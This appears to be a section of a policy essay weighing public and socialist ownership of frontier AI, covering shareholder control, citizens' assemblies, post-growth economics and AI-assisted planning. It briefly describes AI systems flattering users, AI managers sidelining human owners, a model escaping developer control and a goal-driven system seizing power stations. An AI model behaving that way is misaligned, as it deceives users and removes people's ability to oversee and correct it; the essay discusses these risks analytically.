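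The same example shows two limits. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, so a public owner's decision to stop did not bind its rival. And Nixon could end the programme quickly because few people could block him. A president who wanted to remove a model's safeguards would meet as little resistance from a state-owned laboratory. Anthropic's lawsuit slowed the government down, which is harmful when the government is trying to prevent a disaster and helpful when it is abusing its power.

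### Whether shareholders would stay in control

Public shares might also stop giving the public control if AI systems came to run the companies. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares future shareholders to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within one or two centuries they became minor figures in most industrial countries. New wealth came from factories and railways, which they did not own, and they were poorly placed to judge which new businesses would succeed.

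The essay expects AI systems that trade on their own account to displace human owners in a similar way. Suppose the economy grows in rounds, each so large that earlier wealth hardly matters, and existing owners capture a fraction *r* of the new wealth each time. Their share after *n* rounds is

share = rⁿ.

If 1 percent of new wealth goes to newcomers in each round, the original owners still hold half after 69 rounds. If 10 percent does, they fall below half after seven. According to the essay, owners today probably capture less than half of new wealth. If they captured exactly half, their share would drop below 1 percent in seven rounds. These figures assume extreme growth in each round, and slower growth would dilute the owners more slowly.

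This part of the argument applies poorly to a state. An aristocrat had to guess which factory to buy into, but a government can require every new company to hand over shares. Sanders's bill would do this once a company earned enough from AI. A government can also tax whatever it does not own, and the essay itself predicts that people's political power will outlast their economic power. A one-time transfer of shares in today's leading companies would be more vulnerable, because growth could move to companies the public did not own, as it once moved from aristocrats' farmland to factories.

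The essay's last argument is more troubling for public ownership. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and can focus on it in a way that an investor with many holdings cannot. In practice, shareholders do little more than prevent the worst excesses. If the managers were AI systems that worked faster than people and coordinated easily with each other, human owners might keep their legal rights long after they had stopped making real decisions.

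A commission with half the votes in a company would be much stronger than scattered small investors. But its seven members would have to supervise every large AI company in the country, and they would probably need AI systems to check what the AI managers told them. If the same companies supplied those systems, the commission would be relying on the companies it supervised to check their own managers.

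*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic side of such arguments unconvincing, because a small fraction of people would still own capital and earn significant income from it. That is a good reply to the fear that everyone would become poor, and public shares would extend the income to the rest of the population. But the reply does not help much with the problem of control. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* also expects people to live well while they lose influence. It proposes preventing the creation of AI agents that can pursue long-term goals and support themselves without human oversight, partly by requiring systems that people can audit and control. Such a rule would be as useful for private companies as for public ones.

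### Institutions for workers and citizens

Some socialists accept much of the criticism of state control. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* says it "borders on pure fantasy" to assume that state ownership will produce AI that reflects the popular will, and it argues against leaving AI to elected officials. It focuses on who is affected by AI and how deeply, and says workers whose jobs are at risk are quite possibly the largest group with a stake in the technology. It argues that people whose lives AI is reshaping should have real power over how companies develop and use it. On this view, public ownership needs supporting institutions, which might include workplace councils that bargain over the introduction of AI and citizens' panels that set rules for models.

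Votes are hard to weight by how deeply a decision affects each person. A translation model may end one translator's career and save each of a thousand readers a little money. The readers would win if everyone had an equal vote. Giving more votes to people who stand to lose more might let the translator win, but somebody would have to decide how much each loss counts.

Wilkins and Tucker include Volkswagen among the companies whose public owners limit the offshoring of jobs. Employees hold half of the 20 seats on its supervisory board, and the German state of Lower Saxony holds two more. This representation did not stop the company from fitting millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, a fraud that American regulators exposed in 2015. The board's worker and state members had a strong interest in protecting German jobs and much less interest in protecting the people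 who breathed the exhaust. It is also unclear how much most of them knew about the software, and an AI commission would have the same problem getting information.

AI companies have tried consulting the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles Anthropic uses to train a model. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The organisers kept the statements with broad support across groups with different opinions, combined similar ones and rewrote them as principles. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it emphasised objectivity and accessibility more.

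Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. So ordinary people can write rules that work, which weakens the claim that AI is too technical for them. But the method selected for agreement and left out statements that divided people, such as those about giving priority to marginalised groups, even though a democracy most needs a procedure for divisive questions.

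In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design and test ways of collecting public views. The teams found that people's opinions changed often and that people with poor internet access were hard to reach. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers from its models. It compared the rankings with its written rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules.

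In all these experiments the developer chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. It asked the public how a chatbot should talk to people, not whether to train a more capable model or sell it to the Pentagon. The experiments are good evidence that public input is practical, but they gave the public no power.

Citizens' assemblies have sometimes had more influence. Between 2016 and 2018, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge heard evidence on several subjects and recommended legalising abortion. In a binding referendum in May 2018, about 66 percent of voters approved the constitutional change that allowed this. In France, 150 citizens who proposed climate measures in 2020 had only President Macron's promise to pass their ideas on "without a filter", and parliament adopted a much weaker law.

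A law could give an AI assembly a firmer role, for example by requiring a developer to follow the assembly's rules on surveillance unless the legislature voted to overrule them. Assemblies take months, about as long as developers take to replace a model, so assemblies are better suited to setting standing rules than to deciding on each release. This arrangement could apply to a private developer as well as a public one. A state that owned the developer could adopt or abandon it more easily.

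### Which public should decide

A developer owned by the American public would answer to about 4 percent of the world's population. The Pentagon dispute shows how easily everyone else can be overlooked. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. A commission answerable to American voters would have little reason to extend that protection to foreigners.

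In an exchange reported in *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?*, Tucker suggested that any country could demand shares from an AI company as a condition of operating there, but that a lasting international system would probably give the company's home country a larger claim. The post itself raises a concern about trust. Europeans who already worry that the American government might cut off their access to ChatGPT would worry more if that government owned part of OpenAI, and might turn to models from their own countries. American public ownership could therefore increase the number of national AI projects, and perhaps the number of governments racing each other.

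An international developer would spread control more widely. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* weighs the arguments for and against one and includes a draft treaty. Any such treaty has to allocate votes, and each method gives some people too little say. One vote per country would give Iceland as much say as India. Votes in proportion to funding would favour the United States. Votes in proportion to population would nominally be the most equal, but many people cannot remove the government that would vote on their behalf.

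Random selection avoids this last problem. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world, who discussed climate change and presented a declaration at the UN summit in Glasgow. The assembly was a serious attempt to represent humanity rather than its governments, but no government had to respond to the declaration.

How a town's schools use an AI tutor mostly concerns that town, and a country can make its own rules about AI in its courts. But a model that could help someone create a pandemic endangers people everywhere, and no parliament represents them all. The nearest available substitute is an agreement between governments, with inspections to check that each one complies. It would have to cover both public and private developers.

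## Whether democratic ownership requires fundamental economic change

Premise 5 is that collective ownership of frontier AI requires new rules for allocating investment and ownership across the economy. This could mean that a society needs these rules to obtain democratic ownership, to keep it, or to get safe AI from it. The evidence differs for each claim, and a person can accept one without the others.

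### Obtaining ownership and keeping it

Few writers think a country must replace its economic system before the public can take over an AI developer. Even Current Affairs' *The Only Ethical Model for AI is Socialism*, which treats private ownership of AI as theft, accepts that a regulated market economy could put AI under democratic control, though it says this would be easier under socialism. Britain remained capitalist after nationalising its coal mines in 1947 and its railways in 1948.

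Common Wealth comes closer to premise 5. It argues that AI can be developed safely and democratically, but not within the present market structure. Its proposals include worker seats on company boards and public compute that favours democratically owned organisations. These would change the AI industry substantially but leave most of the economy as it is.

There is a better case that economic change would help a society keep democratic ownership. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist for Sweden's main trade union confederation, proposed that large companies give new shares worth a fifth of their yearly profits to funds acting for employees. A company that earned 10 percent a year on its value would issue shares worth 2 percent of that value each year. The funds would own half of the company after *n* years, where

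1.02ⁿ = 2, so n ≈ 35.

Business owners campaigned against the plan for years. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and the government elected in 1991 abolished the funds.

Private owners controlled most Swedish investment throughout those years, so they had the means to fight back. Norway's oil fund has survived in a similar economy, but it invests only abroad and has never threatened to take control of Norwegian companies. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that a market economy tolerates public ownership more easily when the public wants only income, whereas premise 4 requires control.

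### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill and colleagues make the claim about safety. They argue from post-growth economics, which holds that wealthy countries should stop pursuing higher GDP and aim directly at wellbeing, equality and a sustainable environment. Their argument has five steps:

1. The present economy has endless growth as its goal.
2. AI built in such an economy will pursue growth too.
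3. A very capable system that pursues one goal without limit could sacrifice people to it.
4. Competition for profit drives companies into an arms race, at the expense of safety.
5. An economy that aimed for "enough" would greatly reduce these dangers. It would give AI several limited goals, cap its use of resources, and turn the leading laboratories into not-for-profit bodies under collective ownership.

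Their evidence bears on some steps in the argument much more than on others. They collected twelve measures of AI's growth, including the compute used to train frontier models, which doubled about every five months between 2010 and 2024. They compared five scenarios for AI's effect on world output, ranging from modest growth to human extinction. They also studied 417 occupations. In the 2013 data, the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be less satisfying, but by 2023 that relationship had weakened or reversed.

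These findings support the view that AI could change society quickly and take over work that people value. None of them tests whether a model acquires the goal of the economy around it.

### From an economy's goal to a model's goal

Developers reward a model for accurate predictions, correct solutions and well-rated answers, not for raising GDP, which is a statistic that governments compile afterwards. This contradicts O'Neill and colleagues' claim that in a growth economy "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal".

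A weaker version of the inference has better support, because a company's incentives affect what it rewards. In their August 2026 essay *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Nathan Sanders observe that major models flatter people far more than other people do and often answer confidently without evidence. They blame developers for choosing to please users. A company that depends on subscriptions has an obvious reason to make that choice. Still, a model that flatters its users has not adopted the company's goal of making money, let alone the goal of economic growth.

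In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) argues that whoever controls an AI system's data, compute, expertise and energy decides what it optimises for, so the conflict is between groups of people rather than between people and machines. He wants the people affected by AI decisions to have a say in them. If he is right, changing a system's owner could change its objective even in an economy that kept growing.

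The inference also leaves out the technical half of the alignment problem, which is that developers cannot yet reliably give a model exactly the goals they intend. A post-growth laboratory that wanted its model to value "enough" would have the same difficulty, and could end up with a model that had different goals. It might have more time to work on the problem if nobody was racing it, so the argument about competition is the sounder part of the case. That argument concerns people's incentives, and race models support it up to a point, though governments can race as well.

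### Thresholds, caps and not-for-profit laboratories

The post-growth alternative to maximising is satisficing, which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any one goal to an extreme. Suppose two plans are each scored out of 100 on health and on employment. The first scores 95 and 20, and the second scores 55 and 55. A planner who maximises the total picks the first plan, by 115 to 110, but one who requires at least 50 on each measure picks the second, because good health cannot make up for mass unemployment.

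O'Neill and colleagues take their thresholds from the "Doughnut", a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum people need, and its outer ring marks the most damage the planet can bear. O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI system told to keep humanity between the rings than from one told to maximise GDP.

That seems right, but thresholds do not rule out dangerous ways of reaching them. A system designed to maximise the certainty of keeping emissions under a limit might still try to take control of every power station, since more control would increase that certainty. It would also ignore any need that nobody had thought to list. O'Neill and colleagues address this danger more directly in another proposal, which favours specialised tools that people operate over agents that act on their own.

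Resource caps do not depend on anyone's goals. Suppose governments froze the energy use of data centres at its present level. According to the figures that O'Neill and colleagues collected, the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubles about every 23 months. If owners kept replacing old chips, computing capacity could still grow each year by a factor of

2^(12/23) ≈ 1.44.

Epoch AI has measured growth in compute of about 3.3-fold a year, which would multiply today's total by almost 400 in five years. Under an energy cap, the total would instead grow about sixfold, and better training methods would let developers do more with it. A cap would therefore greatly slow the industry without stopping it, provided that every major country took part. But governments could impose the same cap on private companies, so it is a weak reason for changing who owns them.

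OpenAI's history gives some support to the idea that the surrounding economy matters. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015. By 2019 they had concluded that donations would never pay for the compute they wanted, and created a for-profit arm to attract investors. A non-profit laboratory in a market economy still needs funding, and investors expect a return. But a government could also have provided the money without first giving up economic growth.

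### Who directs investment

Some socialists locate the problem earlier, in decisions about which technologies to build. Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University, writes in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that venture capitalists, executives and state bureaucracies now make these decisions with profit and geopolitical rivalry in mind. As an example of the result, Common Wealth says the market is more likely to supply landlords with AI that screens tenants than to supply tenants with AI that screens abusive landlords.

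Benanav wants to cut the link between profit and control over investment. In his model, people would receive credits they could spend only on consumption, while firms would trade with one another in points, a separate currency. A successful firm could not turn its leftover points into personal income or save them to finance expansion. Investment Boards would decide which large projects to fund. Their members would be technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and wider society.

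Firms could still experiment within their operating budgets. A school, for example, could try out existing AI tools without asking anyone. But if it wanted a new district-wide system costing 20 to 30 million points, and the board had 100 million a year for all of education, the school would have to show that the system deserved the points more than other projects did. Similarly, whatever its past profits, a company that wanted an enormous data centre would have to persuade a board that the data centre would do more good than, say, better public transport.

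This design addresses what happened in Sweden, because private owners could no longer build up the wealth to buy back control. It does less for safety, because a board might well fund a dangerous model in the hope of curing diseases.

Benanav's assessment of AI also shows how a board could misjudge a technology. He writes that AI agents are "repeatedly announced but remain undelivered", and that AI lacks the falling costs of a true technological revolution. But agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI of a given quality has become much cheaper. Private investors make mistakes too, but an investor who disagrees with the others can still fund a project alone.

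Benanav was answering the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who thinks a new owner and better procedures would change too little. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, Morozov objects to the socialist habit of treating technology as neutral equipment that a better government can take over. He argues that a closed, general-purpose model used through a chat window reflects commercial choices about scale, secrecy and dependence, and that people form their values partly by using such tools, so no assembly can settle in advance what the tools should be for. He would rather see many experiments, such as a city's open model trained on public documents, or models of endangered languages that artists and archivists build.

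Benanav replies that Morozov never explains who would choose between these experiments, many of which would need chips, energy and skilled staff. The criticism is fair, especially at the frontier, where a single training run can use resources that would support hundreds of local projects. Morozov's experiments could make AI more varied and useful, but they would leave the most capable models with whoever could afford them.

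In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov argues that Benanav says almost nothing about how any country would get from its present economy to Investment Boards, or why voters would want to. Benanav's design would reduce private power most where the design has already been adopted, so the difficulty of getting it adopted is a serious weakness.

### Whether AI could plan an economy

A public body could own every AI developer without planning the rest of the economy. Some people hope that AI could also make economy-wide planning workable. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence might remove the computing limit on central planning, so that societies could allocate goods by need instead of price. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang's claim that AI offers "a real alternative to the market signals".

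The debate over planning goes back to 1920, when the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a society without private ownership of factories and machines would have no market prices for them, so planners could not tell which of two production methods wasted more. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them for goods in short supply and lowering them for goods that piled up. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, Lange later thought a computer could solve the necessary equations in less than half a second.

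The equations themselves are simple. Imagine an economy that makes only chips and electricity. Each unit of chips takes 0.2 units of electricity to make, and each unit of electricity uses up 0.1 units of chips. If people want 100 units of each for themselves, total production must satisfy

chips = 100 + 0.1 × electricity

electricity = 100 + 0.2 × chips.

The answer is about 112 units of chips and 122 units of electricity. A real economy has millions of products, but computers can solve very large systems of this kind.

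Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, conceded this point, writing that once a planner has all the relevant information, the remaining problem is "purely one of logic". He objected that no planner could have that information. Much of it consists of short-lived local facts, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo, and it loses its usefulness when officials condense it into statistics.

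Prices avoid this difficulty. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why the price rose. A faster computer therefore does not overcome Hayek's objection unless it also helps the planner learn such facts.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could do this. It can record know-how that used to exist only in people's heads, and it lets one decision-maker take in far more information. In their model, a headquarters deals with *N* local managers but can coordinate only *K* of their assets, such as shops. Coordination makes a manager's effort λ times as valuable, and a manager working alone can realise a fraction α of the uncoordinated value. If managers' knowledge can move to the headquarters, central ownership is sure to be more efficient when

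λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

The table uses 100 managers and an α of one half.

| Shops the headquarters can coordinate | Value of coordination (λ) above which central ownership wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 |

As AI lets a headquarters handle more shops, a smaller advantage from coordination is enough to make central control worthwhile. But in the same model, it is better to leave ownership with the managers if their knowledge cannot be transferred.

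Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from companies. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. In 1987, Walmart's headquarters began tracking sales in every store by satellite. But these firms planned within a market, where they could look up the price of flour or fuel, and a rival could replace them if they planned badly.

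Their model also predicts larger companies and more concentrated industries, so the central planner that AI creates may be a private company. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) similarly argued that Google and Microsoft were already centralising information.

Cosmos Institute replies that markets create knowledge as well as passing it on. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. People wanted it only once it existed, so no planner could have found that preference in the data. This is a strong argument for letting people try things that experts expect to fail, but a weaker one for private ownership, because a publicly owned firm can also launch an unpopular idea if its managers have enough freedom.

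Cosmos Institute is less convincing when it treats human judgement as something AI can never replicate. It admits that driving was once a standard example of knowledge that nobody could put into words, and cars now drive themselves. In The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead argues that nobody can collect enough data to predict systems whose parts keep influencing one another, however good the AI.

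Formal work has not settled the dispute. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) proves that in some situations people who exchange messages with each other can reach an efficient result with exponentially less communication than a planner who gathers all the information. This supports Hayek, but the theorem is about how people communicate, not what they own, so a planner whose AI agents could negotiate with every firm might achieve some of the same reduction.

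In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) found that a planner outperformed a simulated market in an artificial economy of 150 sectors, but says this does not show planning to be superior. The planner's average loss, a combined score for problems such as unmet needs and poor quality, was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market. The planner could use the full table of what each sector needed from the others, while the firms could not. There were also only 140 firms, and in one representative run about 41 percent of sectors had none.

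Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that neither Mises nor Hayek proved planning impossible in principle. Even if planning is possible, that doesn't make it a sensible policy. AI will probably let governments plan railways, hospitals and electricity grids much better, but a country that abolished prices altogether would be risking its economy on an untested system.

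### Reform within a market economy

The public can own productive assets without abolishing prices, and it already does so on a large scale through sovereign wealth funds. Property-owning democracy, which the philosopher John Rawls developed from the work of the economist James Meade, is more ambitious. Firms still compete and people still trade, but the law spreads capital and education widely from the start so that no small group can dominate the economy or politics. A welfare state, by contrast, lets a few people own most of the capital and then taxes them to help everyone else.

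Applied to AI, property-owning democracy might mean heavy taxes on large inheritances and a stake in the industry for every citizen. Whether this counts as fundamental economic change depends partly on the definition, because each measure looks like an ordinary tax or grant, but together they would change who owns most of the economy. The approach suits people who worry mainly about labour's falling share of income, but offers less to those who worry about safety, since millions of small shareholders cannot easily coordinate their votes.

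Schneier and Sanders reject the idea that AI's problems all come from capitalism, or all from the technology. In their example, an AI assistant saves a doctor time. The doctor could spend that time with patients, or managers could give the doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. Which happens depends on the incentives, since the software is the same. Their remedies would all leave a market economy in place. They propose higher taxes on profits, strict antitrust enforcement, charges for environmental damage, and a legal duty for companies to consider people other than their main shareholders.

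The separation is useful but hard to maintain for safety. Flattery is a technical fault that developers could reduce, but they have a commercial reason not to. Schneier and Sanders also dismiss pauses and government screening of frontier models because they think these measures neglect the social problems behind AI. That may be true of jobs and energy bills, but a model that escapes its developer's control would be dangerous under any tax system, and screening might catch it.

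Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also favour reforming institutions. They expect AI to be transformative but think that people and organisations will adapt slowly, and that the pace of adaptation will determine AI's effects more than the pace at which its capabilities improve. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If they are right, governments have time to strengthen courts, regulators and public services, and the change described in premise 5 is more drastic than the problem requires. If AI that automates research brings dangers much faster, both gradual reform and a new economic system may come too late.

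### Rivalry between states

State-directed economies have pursued growth and taken risks without private shareholders. Soviet planners judged factories largely by how much they produced. In 1983 Soviet engineers noticed that the control rods in one type of nuclear reactor could briefly increase its power when operators inserted them. The operators at Chernobyl did not know this when they shut down their reactor in 1986, and it exploded. Officials had production targets to meet and a habit of secrecy, even though no company was trying to save money for its owners.

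O'Neill and colleagues could answer that the Soviet Union was neither democratic nor post-growth. That defends their own proposal well, but not socialism in general. But no large industrial country has deliberately given up growth, so nobody knows how one would behave with a rival ahead of it in AI. A country that changed its economy alone might let others take the lead in AI. China already combines a state-directed economy with a strong push to develop AI, and a post-growth United States would still have to decide how to respond.

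### Whether a transition would come in time

Economic systems usually change slowly. Sweden took eight years to turn Meidner's proposal into a weak law. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, in February 2019, less than eight years before the agents of late 2026. AI progress has also sped up. Using data up to November 2025, O'Neill and colleagues found that the length of task AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. A year later, METR put the doubling time on a similar measure at about 3.6 months.

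Governments can move much faster in an emergency. American factories stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, about two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and turned to weapons. The government redirected production without taking over the car companies, which went back to making cars after the war. The example shows that a state can quickly change what an economy invests in, but it does not suggest that new ownership rules would come as fast or last as long.

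A supporter of premise 5 who expects dangerous AI soon therefore needs a way to contain the danger during the transition. Current Affairs suggests a moratorium on activities that increase existential risk. But premise 3 rules out a moratorium along with other regulation, unless regulation can work for a few years before companies weaken it. That is possible, though the supporter then has to explain why a government strong enough to stop the whole industry could not keep regulating it.

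### What growth and abundance would pay for

Growth pays for many of the things reformers want. If an economy grows by 2 percent a year and the government taxes 40 percent of output, revenue rises each year by 0.8 percent of output without an increase in tax rates. Without growth, extra money for safety research or pensions has to come from higher taxes or cuts elsewhere.

Post-growth economists reply that beyond a certain point extra income does little for wellbeing, so rich countries could move resources away from luxuries and take the benefits of better technology as free time. If output per hour rose by 2.1 percent a year, as it recently has in American business, a 40-hour week could shrink to about 32 and a half hours in ten years with no loss of output. But O'Neill and colleagues also want to use AI's productivity gains to fund a guaranteed job for anyone who needs one. Gains taken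 as free time cannot also fund those jobs, so a society would have to choose between shorter hours and more public services.

The objection also leaves out that OpenAI and Anthropic spend far more of their revenue on compute for building the next model than on safety teams. Faster growth makes AI safer only if the safety work it funds reduces risk by more than the faster race increases it.

Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, think it would create so much wealth that society could accept socialism even if it were very inefficient. Suppose superintelligence could make a capitalist economy a thousand times as productive as today's, but a socialist economy would waste 99 percent of that potential. The socialist economy would still produce ten times as much as today's, enough for everyone to live very well. On this view, society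 should end private control of capital shortly before superintelligence arrives, because it might be impossible to remove the owners afterwards.

The arithmetic answers the objection that socialism is inefficient, but there are other objections. Whoever controlled the state at that moment would also control the superintelligence, and citizens might have no way to remove them. A capitalist rival with the same technology would also have a hundred times the output and could spend some of it on weapons. The plan also depends on the enormous expansion of production that post-growth economists want to prevent. O'Neill and colleagues fear that unlimited cheap goods would lead to ecological collapse, and they want communities to decide together how much is enough.
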